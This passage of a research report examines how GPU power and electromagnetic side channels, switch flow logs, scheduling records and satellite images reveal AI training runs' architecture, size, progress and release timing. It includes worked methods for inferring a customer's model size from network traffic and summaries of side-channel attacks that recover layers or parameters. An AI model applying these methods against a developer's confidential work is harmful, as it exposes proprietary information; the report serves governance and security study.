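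These scores are less impressive than they sound. Four of the eight language models belong to one family, T5, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. Each T5 model also has a different number of attention heads, so a classifier that recognized which of the four was running would get that number right every time without measuring it. In Meta's family, the classifier had only two models to choose between.

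Like a fingerprint database, the classifier can therefore recognize a model whose recordings it already has. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it to detect known architectures. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a related attack on ordinary computer processors. The attack first identified a network's family from its power draw and then searched for its settings.

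A rival could use fingerprinting to identify which open model a company had built its product on. An unreleased model would not be in the database, but the rival might notice that it resembled an earlier model from the same developer.

### Reconstructing an unfamiliar model

Electromagnetic measurements can reveal more because they are fast enough to follow individual operations. Maia and colleagues held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took about 47,000 readings a second. They trained a classifier to recognize types of operation, such as convolution (sliding a filter across an image), rather than whole models. It could therefore label an unfamiliar network one operation at a time.

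The researchers recovered the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. On average, they would have had to correct about 12 percent of the operations to get the full sequence. They also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, such as filter size, with 96 to 97 percent accuracy. Some test networks had several hundred operations, but all were either image networks or older designs for processing sequences. The attacker also had to know the input size and, for the best results, own the same type of GPU. On GPUs missing from the training data, the share of correctly labeled readings ranged from 61 to 94 percent.

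*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a sensor outside the computer. Components such as the memory clock constantly emit weak radio signals, whose strength varies as the GPU reads and writes its memory. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so the changes in the signal reflect the sequence of layers. Using an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack, the team tested its system on five consumer GPUs, with 260 architectures that were new to it. The system identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings with 94.0 percent.

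Distance and unfamiliar hardware reduced accuracy. Layer identification was still about 87 percent accurate at five meters but fell to 42 percent at seven. Accuracy averaged about 70 percent when the team trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another. The tests included BERT, an early language model. For newer models such as Llama, the team showed only that the signal has a visible pattern. The team left models spread over several GPUs to future work.

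To save effort, Xiao and colleagues first trained their system on records of memory activity inside the GPU, which raised its accuracy on layers from 92.5 to 97.6 percent. A detailed log of memory reads and writes therefore contains much of the same information as the radio signal, and a host operator might be able to collect one through ordinary monitoring, without an antenna.

Other researchers have tried to recover the parameters themselves. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted parameters from a two-layer image network by placing a probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. They also picked up signals from a desktop GPU running a language model, from a meter away and through glass, but they describe this work as exploratory. These results are not evidence that anyone could copy a large model this way.

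| Experiment | Readings per second | What it recovered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 7 | Which known model is running | One A40, models up to about 3 billion parameters |
| Maia and colleagues | 47,000 | Sequence of operations and some layer settings | Single GPUs, mostly image networks |
| Xiao and colleagues | 8 million | Layers and their settings | Five consumer GPUs, one at a time |
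| Horvath and colleagues | 20 billion | Parameters | Two-layer network on a small computer |

Recovering more detail required much faster readings. The monitoring software on the Solar Open cluster took one reading every 30 seconds, which is far too slow to show a layer and usually too slow to show a training step. A host could still compare average levels at that rate, and the *Energon* classifier may have relied mostly on those.

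### Whether the counters preserve privacy

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because a monitor that reads them has no access to the model's parameters, training data or settings. Two of the nine are power draw and temperature, the two signals Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify models.

The two papers are compatible because Rahman and Tajdari describe what the monitor reads, while Chaudhuri and colleagues tested what someone can infer from those readings, which is what developers care about. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) apply this stricter standard in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, where they write that monitoring must avoid leaking model architectures as well as training data.

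By this standard, nobody has shown that the nine counters preserve privacy. Rahman and Tajdari measured how well their classifier recognized training, but not how well a different classifier could use the same recordings to recognize a model. There is some reason to expect that it could. They cite WAVE, another monitoring system designed to protect privacy, which distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE used 24 much more detailed counters, and reading them made the work at least 13 times slower, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the nine counters.

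The counter for memory in use puts an upper limit on the model's size. This limit can be fairly informative when a developer trains a small model on one GPU, but it is nearly useless in a large run. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.3 petabytes in total. If that memory had been nearly full, the counters would have added up to more than 250 times the 4.9 terabytes that the parameters and optimizer data need at 12 bytes per parameter. The rest would have been duplicate copies and temporary results.

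Several other differences make it harder to recover the architecture of a large model in training. Each chip's readings cover only a few layers, or part of a layer. A rack's meter measures the combined power of its chips, which blurs the details further. *Energon* compared models of up to about 3 billion parameters, whose power draw differed visibly, but these differences should shrink once every model is large enough to keep the chip near its power limit.

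Some differences favor the observer, however. Maia and colleagues needed only a single pass through the network, while a training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so an observer could average out the noise. A host operator also has separate readings from each chip, knows the exact hardware, and can run any number of open models on identical machines to build a labeled collection. The host doesn't need to reconstruct every layer, either, since it may be enough to learn whether a model is a mixture of experts. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded two mixture-of-experts models along with 15 dense ones, but they sorted the recordings only by activity and did not try to tell the two designs apart.

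Slow counters probably reveal much less about a large training run than the *Energon* scores suggest, but this judgment is based on physics rather than a test. A fairly simple experiment would settle much of the question. Someone could train a range of models on a few dozen servers, give a second team only the once-a-second counters, and see how much of each architecture that team could recover.

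The claim that such readings carry no content also has exceptions. *TranScope* (2026) describes a classifier that used only the performance counters of Intel processors running small language models. It could distinguish film reviews in a well-known dataset from other text, usually with more than 90 percent accuracy, which might reveal whether a model had trained on those reviews. But the test used only 200 texts and compared the reviews with what the paper calls random sequences, so the counters may have reflected the type of text rather than the model's memory of it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how electromagnetic leakage can expose prompts and answers on small devices outside data centers. Both papers concern inference. In training, each GPU processes a large batch of text at once, which should make any single document much harder to pick out.

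How much a monitor reveals also depends on what data it keeps and releases. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from inference without absolute levels of power and memory, so a monitor could discard those levels after using them to rule out non-AI work, or release only the final classification. Monfared and colleagues avoid the built-in counters, mainly because someone who controls the server can reset or forge them. Their method sends the GPU small computing tasks and times the responses, since a busy chip takes longer to reply. The tasks use some power and computing time, and the delays indicate only roughly how busy the chip is.

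When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leakage to Nvidia, the company offered to credit them on its product security page and approved publication. It said that telemetry should be disabled for customers with more sensitive work, such as those using GPUs divided into slices or confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware encrypts a customer's work to protect it from the host. Nvidia also said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that GPU makers let only administrators read the power and temperature sensors.

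Disabling telemetry or restricting it to administrators would stop a neighbor on the same chip from reading it, but neither would affect a current probe on the cable. Disabling it would also remove the readings that Rahman and Tajdari want an inspector to rely on. Restricting it would keep those readings available, but where the host runs the servers, the administrators usually work for the host. Large training runs normally take up whole GPUs, so a developer has less to fear from a neighbor than from the host and the suppliers it shares its monitoring system with.

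## Network and scheduling records in working clusters

The laboratory tests covered one server at most, but switch logs cover a whole training run. At least one cloud platform already uses these logs to reconstruct its customers' runs step by step and find slow network links. Its engineers have not tried to estimate the size of a customer's model, but someone with the same logs and a few assumptions probably could.

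### How a host rebuilds a customer's run

Jiang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, built LLMPrism to find out why customers' training jobs slow down. They cite research that attributes more than 81 percent of slowdowns in large jobs to network congestion. Ordinary diagnostic tools have to run inside the customer's software, where they can slow the training. Customers also rarely share the results, but the network switches already log the traffic.

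LLMPrism first identifies which GPUs belong to the same job. It starts with each GPU in its own group and merges two groups whenever a record shows a transfer between them. GPUs in different jobs don't exchange data, so no group spans two jobs. The records omit tensor-parallel traffic, so one job can still appear as several groups. To combine these, LLMPrism also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

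LLMPrism then labels each pair of communicating GPUs as pipeline or data-parallel. It divides the pair's transfers into training steps by looking for the longer pauses between steps. Pipeline transfers within a step are all the same size, while data-parallel exchanges are much larger and usually break up into flows of several sizes. LLMPrism therefore labels a pair as pipeline if it normally shows only one size per step, and as data-parallel otherwise. Finally, it corrects mislabeled pairs by checking which GPUs belong together. If GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then all three belong to one data-parallel group, and a pipeline label on any pair within that group must be wrong.

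Each step ends with a burst of data-parallel traffic, so LLMPrism uses the end of each burst to mark the end of a step. It then builds a timeline for every GPU, treating the gaps between transfers as computing time, and looks for unusually slow steps, groups or switches. In one case, it found several switches running at 30 to 60 gigabits per second when 100 to 180 was normal.

LLMPrism found 19 jobs from one minute of records on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the people running the jobs confirmed the result. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled every pair correctly from one minute of records. Without the final check, it labeled 96 percent correctly. Its timeline for another job of that size differed from the training software's logs by less than 0.3 percent.

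The team couldn't see outside customers' configurations, so it tested only internal jobs, and six jobs is a small sample for the labels and timelines. But the system has run since October 2024 on a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies. The host's engineers can view the timelines, and the host can now work out the job sizes and parallelism that customers had kept private.

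Hosts have good reasons to keep collecting these records. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes another monitoring system that relies on the regular traffic of large training jobs. The system located network faults with 95.7 percent accuracy, and the monthly failure rate fell by 99.1 percent after engineers repaired nearly all the faulty components. A developer who asked its host to stop logging traffic would probably get slower and less reliable training.

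### From traffic to model size

The following example is an inference about what an observer could do with such records, not a finding of Jiang and colleagues. In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a dense model on 512 H100s, with eight in each server.

The flow records show pipelines of eight GPUs and data-parallel groups of eight. Dividing the job's 512 GPUs by these two factors leaves eight, which must be the degree of tensor parallelism inside the servers. Each copy of the model therefore occupies 64 GPUs.

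At the end of each step, every GPU sends 3.5 gigabytes of data-parallel traffic. In a common method, each GPU in a group of eight sends seven eighths of its gradients while the group adds them up, and the same amount again while the group distributes the total. With 16-bit gradients, that is 2 × 7/8 × 2 bytes, or 3.5 bytes per parameter, so each GPU would hold a billion parameters and the model would have 64 billion. But some developers use more bits. Meta's engineers add up gradients in 32 bits, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That would double the bytes per parameter and halve the estimate, so the gradient traffic alone leaves a range of about 32 to 64 billion parameters.

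The pipeline traffic narrows the range. For each token, a pipeline stage passes on a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. Suppose each server sends the next one 134 megabytes at a time. At two bytes per number, that is 67 million numbers, which could be 8,192 tokens in a model with a width of 8,192, or half as many tokens in a model twice as wide. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives an approximate rule for dense models:

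parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the rule gives 406 billion parameters. At that width, the invented model would have at most 20 layers, which is implausibly few, so the observer settles on a width of 8,192.

The observer also counts 32 of these forward transfers in each four-second step. With 8,192 tokens per transfer and eight copies of the model, the run processes about 2.1 million tokens per step. The two formulas for compute then give the utilization that each possible size would require:

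| Format of the exchange | Bytes sent per parameter | Implied parameters | Implied layers | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughout | 3.5 | 64 billion | 80 | 40% |
| 32-bit gradients out, 16-bit parameters back | 5.25 | 43 billion | 53 | 27% |
| 32-bit throughout | 7 | 32 billion | 40 | 20% |

Utilization in large runs is typically 30 to 50 percent, so an estimate of 64 billion parameters fits best, although 43 billion is possible. By counting steps, the observer can also estimate that the run has processed about 1.4 trillion tokens after 30 days. Flow records could replace the guess about tokens per parameter, which caused most of the error in estimating Llama's size from its GPU-hours.

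Traffic from a real run would be harder to interpret. Meta's communication library splits the traffic between two GPUs into 16 flows to balance the load on the network, so an observer would have to recombine them before counting. Some training software also collects the parameters from other GPUs more than once per step, which could make a model look larger than it is. Jiang and colleagues knew the true configurations of five jobs and could have tested an estimate like this one, but their study had a different purpose.

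### Signs of a mixture-of-experts model

When a developer spreads experts over many GPUs, each GPU sends tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back in every layer that has experts. An observer would see each GPU exchanging data with many others throughout the step, in amounts that vary with the router's choices. Dense models don't produce this pattern, so it would be strong evidence of a mixture of experts. The model would usually have at least as many experts as there are GPUs in the exchange. LLMPrism has no label for such traffic and would probably classify it as data-parallel because the sizes vary.

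Chip telemetry may also hint at whether a model is a mixture of experts. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that GPUs were much less busy when training a mixture-of-experts model than when training a dense one. The servers in that test had only one network card each, which could not keep up with the traffic between experts, so better networks would weaken this signal.

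The absence of expert traffic doesn't show that a model is dense. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 129 experts in each layer, but the team didn't spread the experts over different GPUs, because doing so was no faster. It also used neither tensor nor pipeline parallelism. An observer would have seen only GPUs exchanging parameters and gradients, as in a dense model, and couldn't have used pipeline transfers to count tokens.

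The observer might then try the test that exposed DeepSeek-V3, which compares total parameters with computation, but it would give the wrong answer for Solar Open. That model has 102.6 billion parameters, uses 12 billion for each token, and trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 102.6 billion parameters could have processed 2.3 trillion tokens with that much computation, or about 22 per parameter. Because Upstage trained on so many tokens for the model's size, this figure is close enough to the Chinchilla ratio that an observer could easily conclude that the model was dense.

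### Failures, restarts and returns to earlier checkpoints

Interruptions are easy to see in a scheduling record, though often without their causes. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new supercomputer where engineers had to submit another job to the queue after every error, so anyone who could read the queue could have counted the restarts.

A count of restarts mostly reflects the state of the hardware. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and engineers traced about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the training itself as very stable, with few loss spikes (sudden rises in the model's error) and no need for engineers to intervene to stop the model from diverging. A rival who took the frequent restarts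 as a sign of unstable training would have been wrong. On 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes, it would be even harder to spot the few stops that do reflect unstable training.

A host can tell deliberate stops from failures better than a rival can, because it sees hardware faults and can rule out the stops they caused. Timing may help with the rest. Lablup measured how much work was lost in each of 23 abnormal endings on the Solar Open cluster, about 23 hours in total. When operators ended a job, they tended to do so soon after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of training. Unexpected failures late in the checkpoint interval destroyed two to three hours of work. A stop right after a checkpoint is therefore more likely to be deliberate, although a GPU can also fail at that moment.

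The delay before a run restarts may show whether a person intervened. On one cluster, automatic retries typically came after 11 minutes, while manual restarts came anywhere from immediately to seven hours later. Many attempts never reached training. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand did, and one automatic series failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. The number of sessions would therefore have been a poor measure of the run's progress.

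Developers also stop jobs because the training is going wrong. The Shanghai study covers six months of 2023 on 4,704 GPUs, and its job log distinguishes canceled jobs from failed ones. Canceled jobs made up about 7 percent of jobs but used more than 60 percent of the GPU resources. Common reasons were that researchers had paused a large run to adjust its settings after a loss spike, or that a job had stalled without reporting an error. A canceled job is therefore weak evidence of a training problem.

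After a loss spike, the laboratory's later software returned to an earlier, healthy checkpoint and skipped the text that followed it. In the records, this would look like a job ending, a new job starting on the same number of GPUs, and a large read from storage. The read is about the same size whichever checkpoint the developer chooses, so its volume doesn't show how much training the developer threw away. A host that runs the storage may be able to work that out from the file names or dates. Even then, a restart doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, since Meta's 47 planned interruptions included firmware upgrades and dataset changes.

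### How far a run has got

Checkpoints can give a rough estimate of a training run's progress. In the main phase of pre-training, Upstage used about 55 million tokens per step and eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second on each of 480 GPUs, so a step took about 16 seconds. The 133.5 minutes that Lablup measured between checkpoints is therefore almost exactly 500 steps, or 27.5 billion tokens. An observer who had worked out the batch size and the number of steps between saves could have multiplied the tokens per interval by the 466 checkpoints of that phase to get about 12.8 trillion tokens for the monitored period, nearly two thirds of the pre-training total.

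Upstage must have started saving checkpoints after fewer steps in the phase with the longest texts, when the interval between them was 82 minutes. At 500 steps per checkpoint, the GPUs would have had to process tokens faster than they did with short texts, which is very unlikely because attention takes more work on long ones. An observer with only storage records might have thought that training had sped up, but one who could count steps from network traffic would have noticed the change.

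Someone with the scheduling records can also count checkpoints, because developers test the model as it trains. On one of the two Shanghai clusters, evaluation made up 92.9 percent of jobs but used 0.8 percent of GPU time. Pre-training made up 3.2 percent of jobs and used 94 percent of the time. The laboratory tested every checkpoint on around 60 datasets, usually submitting the tests as a batch of small jobs. Each checkpoint would therefore produce a burst of log entries, visible without access to the storage system.

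Job names can reveal more than any of this. The Shanghai researchers sorted their jobs into types partly by name, and Lablup's timeline of the Solar Open sessions distinguishes versions 2 to 5 of the training run. A developer can easily prevent this leak by giving its jobs meaningless names.

A change in how a developer uses its chips can mark a new phase of training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs in one configuration and 16,384 in another. The larger configuration doubled the number of data-parallel copies from 64 to 128 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens. A scheduling record would show the larger job but not the reason for it, which could be that more chips had become available.

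The chip count would not show the move to long texts. Meta stayed on 16,384 GPUs but split each text over 16 of them, which reduced the number of copies of the model from 128 to eight. Flow records would show this regrouping. Long texts usually come near the end of pre-training, so the regrouping would be a useful sign that pre-training was almost over. For Meta, long-text training took about 800 billion tokens, or 5 percent of the total. Upstage, however, followed its long-text phases with a further 1.15 trillion tokens of mid-training, using the same software and the same kind of training, so an observer could easily have mistaken mid-training for more pre-training.

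Post-training looks more distinctive because it consists of shorter jobs in repeated rounds. In each of six rounds, Meta collected new human ratings and examples, then fine-tuned the model. Upstage split its reinforcement learning into separate processes for generating answers, scoring them and training the model, which would probably appear as a repeating sequence of jobs. Network traffic should also change, because GPUs that only generate text have no gradients to exchange. The burst that LLMPrism uses to find the end of a step would therefore be missing. An observer could count the rounds, but would not know how many the developer planned or when it intended to release the model.

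A host may also recognize a run that resembles earlier ones. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur used scheduling records from the Perlmutter supercomputer to group similar runs without knowing what code they contained. For most of the 21 groups, Cankur could then predict which runs would be unusually slow from network card counters recorded in the first eight minutes. This method needs many past runs of the same kind, so it suits routine jobs better than a single flagship run. It could still help a host notice that a developer had restarted a familiar experiment.

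The best-known test of chip telemetry from a working cluster is *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which distinguished 26 neural network designs from 60 seconds of GPU readings with up to 93 percent accuracy. Accuracy reached only 83 percent with readings from the first minute of a job, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data. Like *Energon*, the classifier could only recognize designs in its training data. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 sets of readings. If sets from the same job ended up in both the training and the test data, accuracy on new jobs would be lower than reported.

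### What leaves no trace

Much of what makes a model good doesn't affect these records. Upstage considers its data curriculum one of its main contributions. During pre-training, the team raised the share of synthetic text from 10 percent to as much as 64 percent and filtered the rest more and more strictly. But processing a token takes the same computation and network traffic whatever the text says. The interval between checkpoints barely changed throughout the main phase that Lablup monitored, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes. At most, a restart might have shown when the data changed.

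The records also omit the loss curve, which shows how the model's error falls during training. A spike in the loss may lead to a restart, but a run that improves steadily produces the same traffic as one that has stopped improving. An observer can likewise see that a developer tested a checkpoint on 60 datasets, and how long the tests took, but not the scores. A completed run is weak evidence of quality, since a developer might finish a disappointing model because it has already paid for the chips.

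Network and scheduling records mostly don't reveal algorithmic ideas, although they may show their effects. Upstage raised its training speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second per GPU. A host could have seen the training steps getting shorter, but not that one gain of nearly 14 percent came from fixing a number format in the part of the model that chooses experts.

Flow records can reveal how a developer divides the work, because the division determines which servers send data to each other. When Upstage expanded from 16 servers to 60, each GPU's speed fell by more than a fifth. The team recovered most of the lost speed by splitting the cluster into six groups of ten servers, so that most traffic stayed within a group. Flow records would show this arrangement directly, and an engineer at the host could copy it without seeing any of Upstage's code.

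## What outsiders learn from public traces, including release dates

Some of what a host could learn from its records is already public. Anyone with satellite images and building permits can estimate how much power a large AI site uses, usually to within a factor of 1.4. A few developers also announce when a training run starts or ends. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how efficiently a developer uses its chips, how many a particular run occupies, or when the model will come out.

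### Measuring a site by its cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns this into an estimate. Analysts find a site through news reports, permits or a search of satellite images for newly cleared land. They count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The power available to the computing equipment, called IT power, is then:

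IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts. The method fails when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

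Outsiders can use permits to learn what operators plan to build. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so operators normally need a permit that lists the number and size of the generators they will install. Some applications include blueprints. But plans change, and not every local government puts its permits online.

Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good test of these methods because its owner later published figures. The site belongs to SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) reported a count of 119 chillers and estimated about 200 megawatts and 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Eight months later, SpaceX's prospectus gave about 210 megawatts and 110,000 chips for the first cluster. The estimate may have drawn partly on Elon Musk's several posts about the site.

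Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, puts the site at 946 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. The power estimate now depends heavily on SpaceX's prospectus, which listed about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts for three phases of construction. Multiplying the total by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946. The cooling visible in June would have supported about 850 megawatts.

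Images also help check a company's claims. When Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Public counts of the gas turbines at the site's power plant also differ. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found 59 in images from mid-May, while the state regulator had confirmed 46 and environmental groups suing over the plant had believed there were 33. Some of the difference may be turbines that arrived between the counts.

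### From power to chips

Power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the analyst knows which chips are using it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified four buildings at the Inner Mongolia site with enough cooling for AI chips. The four could support 286 megawatts. They excluded other buildings that looked almost the same but had few cooling towers.

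Three of them appeared to be running. The analysts saw water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" in the images of fans, which showed that the blades were moving. Local reports suggested that about 76 percent of the area's server racks were occupied. Adjusting for this occupancy, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts in operation, or 18 percent of the figure for Colossus 2.

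Horinger's computing capacity is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Cottier and Bye estimate it as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They had to infer the chip models from Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay before installation. Someone with the host's inventory could count the chips instead.

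There is already a market for this kind of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 2025 estimate for Colossus 2, sells its data center model to companies for business intelligence. Epoch AI publishes its own database for free and estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026. The rest includes many smaller sites. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

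The owner of a site often shares it with other users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025. The range for xAI is 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

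Even an exact total would be a poor guide to any one training run. OpenAI, unusually, has published its total power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. About half of its computation that year went to serving users. In 2024, most of its research and development spending went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### The leak of xAI's utilization rate

Satellite images can't show how much useful work the chips are doing. In spring 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's utilization had been around 11 percent in recent weeks. Its source had seen the figure in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. The figure covered all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, not only those at Colossus 1, the company's first large site.

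A researcher at a rival developer told The Information that xAI's reported 11 percent GPU utilization was appallingly low, though most of its competitors struggled to pass 40 percent. Mujtaba gives figures of 43 percent for Meta and 46 percent for Google in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*.

At 11 percent utilization, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful work as 137,500 at 40 percent. A rival who had counted xAI's chips and assumed typical utilization would have overestimated its useful computation by a factor of 3.6. But xAI could more than triple its useful computation by fixing its software and network, without buying more chips.

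A company that wanted to rent GPUs might have concluded that xAI had some to spare, which would have helped in negotiating a price. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a GPU can be fully booked and still spend most of its time waiting for data. But xAI does seem to have had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than xAI needed to serve users of Grok, its family of models, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. An investor could have read the same figure as a sign that xAI had bought chips faster than it could use them.

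Outsiders can learn little about any particular model from the memo. Training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results, so low average utilization over several weeks could reflect one efficient run and a lot of idle time. Staff may also have distorted the figures. According to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, some teams reran completed tests to make their usage look better. A host or inspector who saw only busy chips could have mistaken these reruns for progress.

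### Training runs that developers announce

Developers sometimes reveal the stage of a run themselves. SpaceX's IPO prospectus became public on May 20, 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the same day mentions Grok 5, "which is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". An amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, adds that the company expects its next models to approach "multiple trillions of parameters". Musk has given a target of about 6 trillion, according to Anna's *What Is Grok 5?* (2026).

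Together these disclosures gave rivals the model's location, its approximate size and the fact that training was under way. Rivals still didn't know how many chips the run was using, and they couldn't work it out from the capacity of Colossus 2 because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site. The prospectus also didn't give the number of training tokens or the share of parameters active for each token. The figure of 6 trillion parameters was a target, which a host could have checked against the size of a checkpoint.

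On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that its next pre-training run would wait until January. This gave rivals an earliest possible date for the resulting model. If the run takes as long as Llama 3.1 405B's, about 78 days, pre-training will end in the second half of March at the earliest, with post-training still to come. But Anthropic could release other models in the meantime by giving an existing one more post-training. Outsiders also can't directly check that a run hasn't started, though a host operator could check its scheduling records for a new job on a very large number of chips.

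### From the end of training to release

The time between the end of training and release varies so much that the end of training is a weak guide to the launch date. Three cases give some idea of the range:

| Model | End of training | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
| Grok 4.5 | Late May 2026 | By late July 2026 | At most two months |
| xAI's 2-trillion-parameter model | Late July 2026, as planned | August 2026, as expected | Up to five weeks, if on schedule |

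The dates for GPT-4 come from OpenAI, whose technical report describes how it tested and improved the model after training ended. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reported Musk's announcement that a 1.5-trillion-parameter model had completed training, and Build Fast with AI (2026) identifies that model as the base of Grok 4.5. Two months later, Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) treated Grok 4.5 as the company's current model, so the gap between training and release may have been anywhere from the promised two or three weeks to about two months. The last row of the table describes only a plan.

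Three models from two developers are too few for a proper forecast, but someone who knew only that training had ended would have to allow for a wait of two weeks to seven months before release. The range is wide partly because developers mean different things by the end of training. When Musk announced that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model was finished, supervised fine-tuning was already under way and reinforcement learning was still to come. An outsider with scheduling records would see that work continuing.

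Some models are also delayed for reasons that metadata doesn't capture. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) reports that Meta delayed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, first to June 2025 and then to "fall or later". Meta's engineers had reportedly struggled to improve the model's capabilities enough. A host might have noticed extra rounds of training, but not the reason for them.

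The delays to Grok 5 suggest a limit on how well any records could predict a release date. xAI originally planned to launch it at the end of 2025, according to R&D World. The expected date then moved to the first quarter of 2026 and later to the second. In August, Musk said that the company planned to release it before the end of the year. Musk presumably had access to everything a host could see and much more, and still missed the first date by at least seven months. A chief executive's public forecasts may be deliberately optimistic, so a neutral reader of the same records might have done better.

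### Signs that a launch is near

Later activity should narrow the release-date forecast, although nobody seems to have published a test of how much. Shortly before a launch, a developer has reason to keep testing the same version of the model, including for safety, rather than each new checkpoint. In the scheduling record, evaluation jobs would continue while training jobs shrank or stopped. A host that also saw storage traffic might notice the developer copying a file the size of the finished weights to several other data centers.

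Growing inference capacity is probably the best sign of an upcoming release, because a developer needs chips ready before the public starts using the model. A host would see many servers load the same weights and run small amounts of test traffic. Reinforcement learning can look similar, but its servers regularly receive updated weights from the training job, while the weights of a model ready for release stay the same.

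The developer may have another innocent reason, such as adding capacity for an older model that has become popular or running the new one only for its own employees. Satellite images can't show which explanation is right. They may show that a site has gained 200 megawatts of cooling, but the cooling looks the same whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

A host that combined all these signs could plausibly predict a launch to within a few weeks, though a failed safety test or a product problem could still move the date at the last moment.

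### What notice of a launch is worth

A rival that knew the date could bring its own launch forward, cut prices first, or delay a weaker model to avoid an unfavorable comparison. Such a response is hard to prove, because two developers can release models in the same week by coincidence. Convincing evidence would be an internal message, or an admission by someone involved, showing that a company had moved its date in response to the other's plans.

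The value to traders is easier to show. Code Mastery Centre's *Grok 5* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the price on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, implied a 33 percent chance that Grok 5 would come out by June 30. The model had still not come out in August, so a bet against it would have cost about 67 cents and paid a dollar, a return of nearly 50 percent in under three months. Someone at the data center who could see that pre-training had a long way to go could have placed that bet with little risk. But by late May, anyone who read the prospectus knew that training was still under way.

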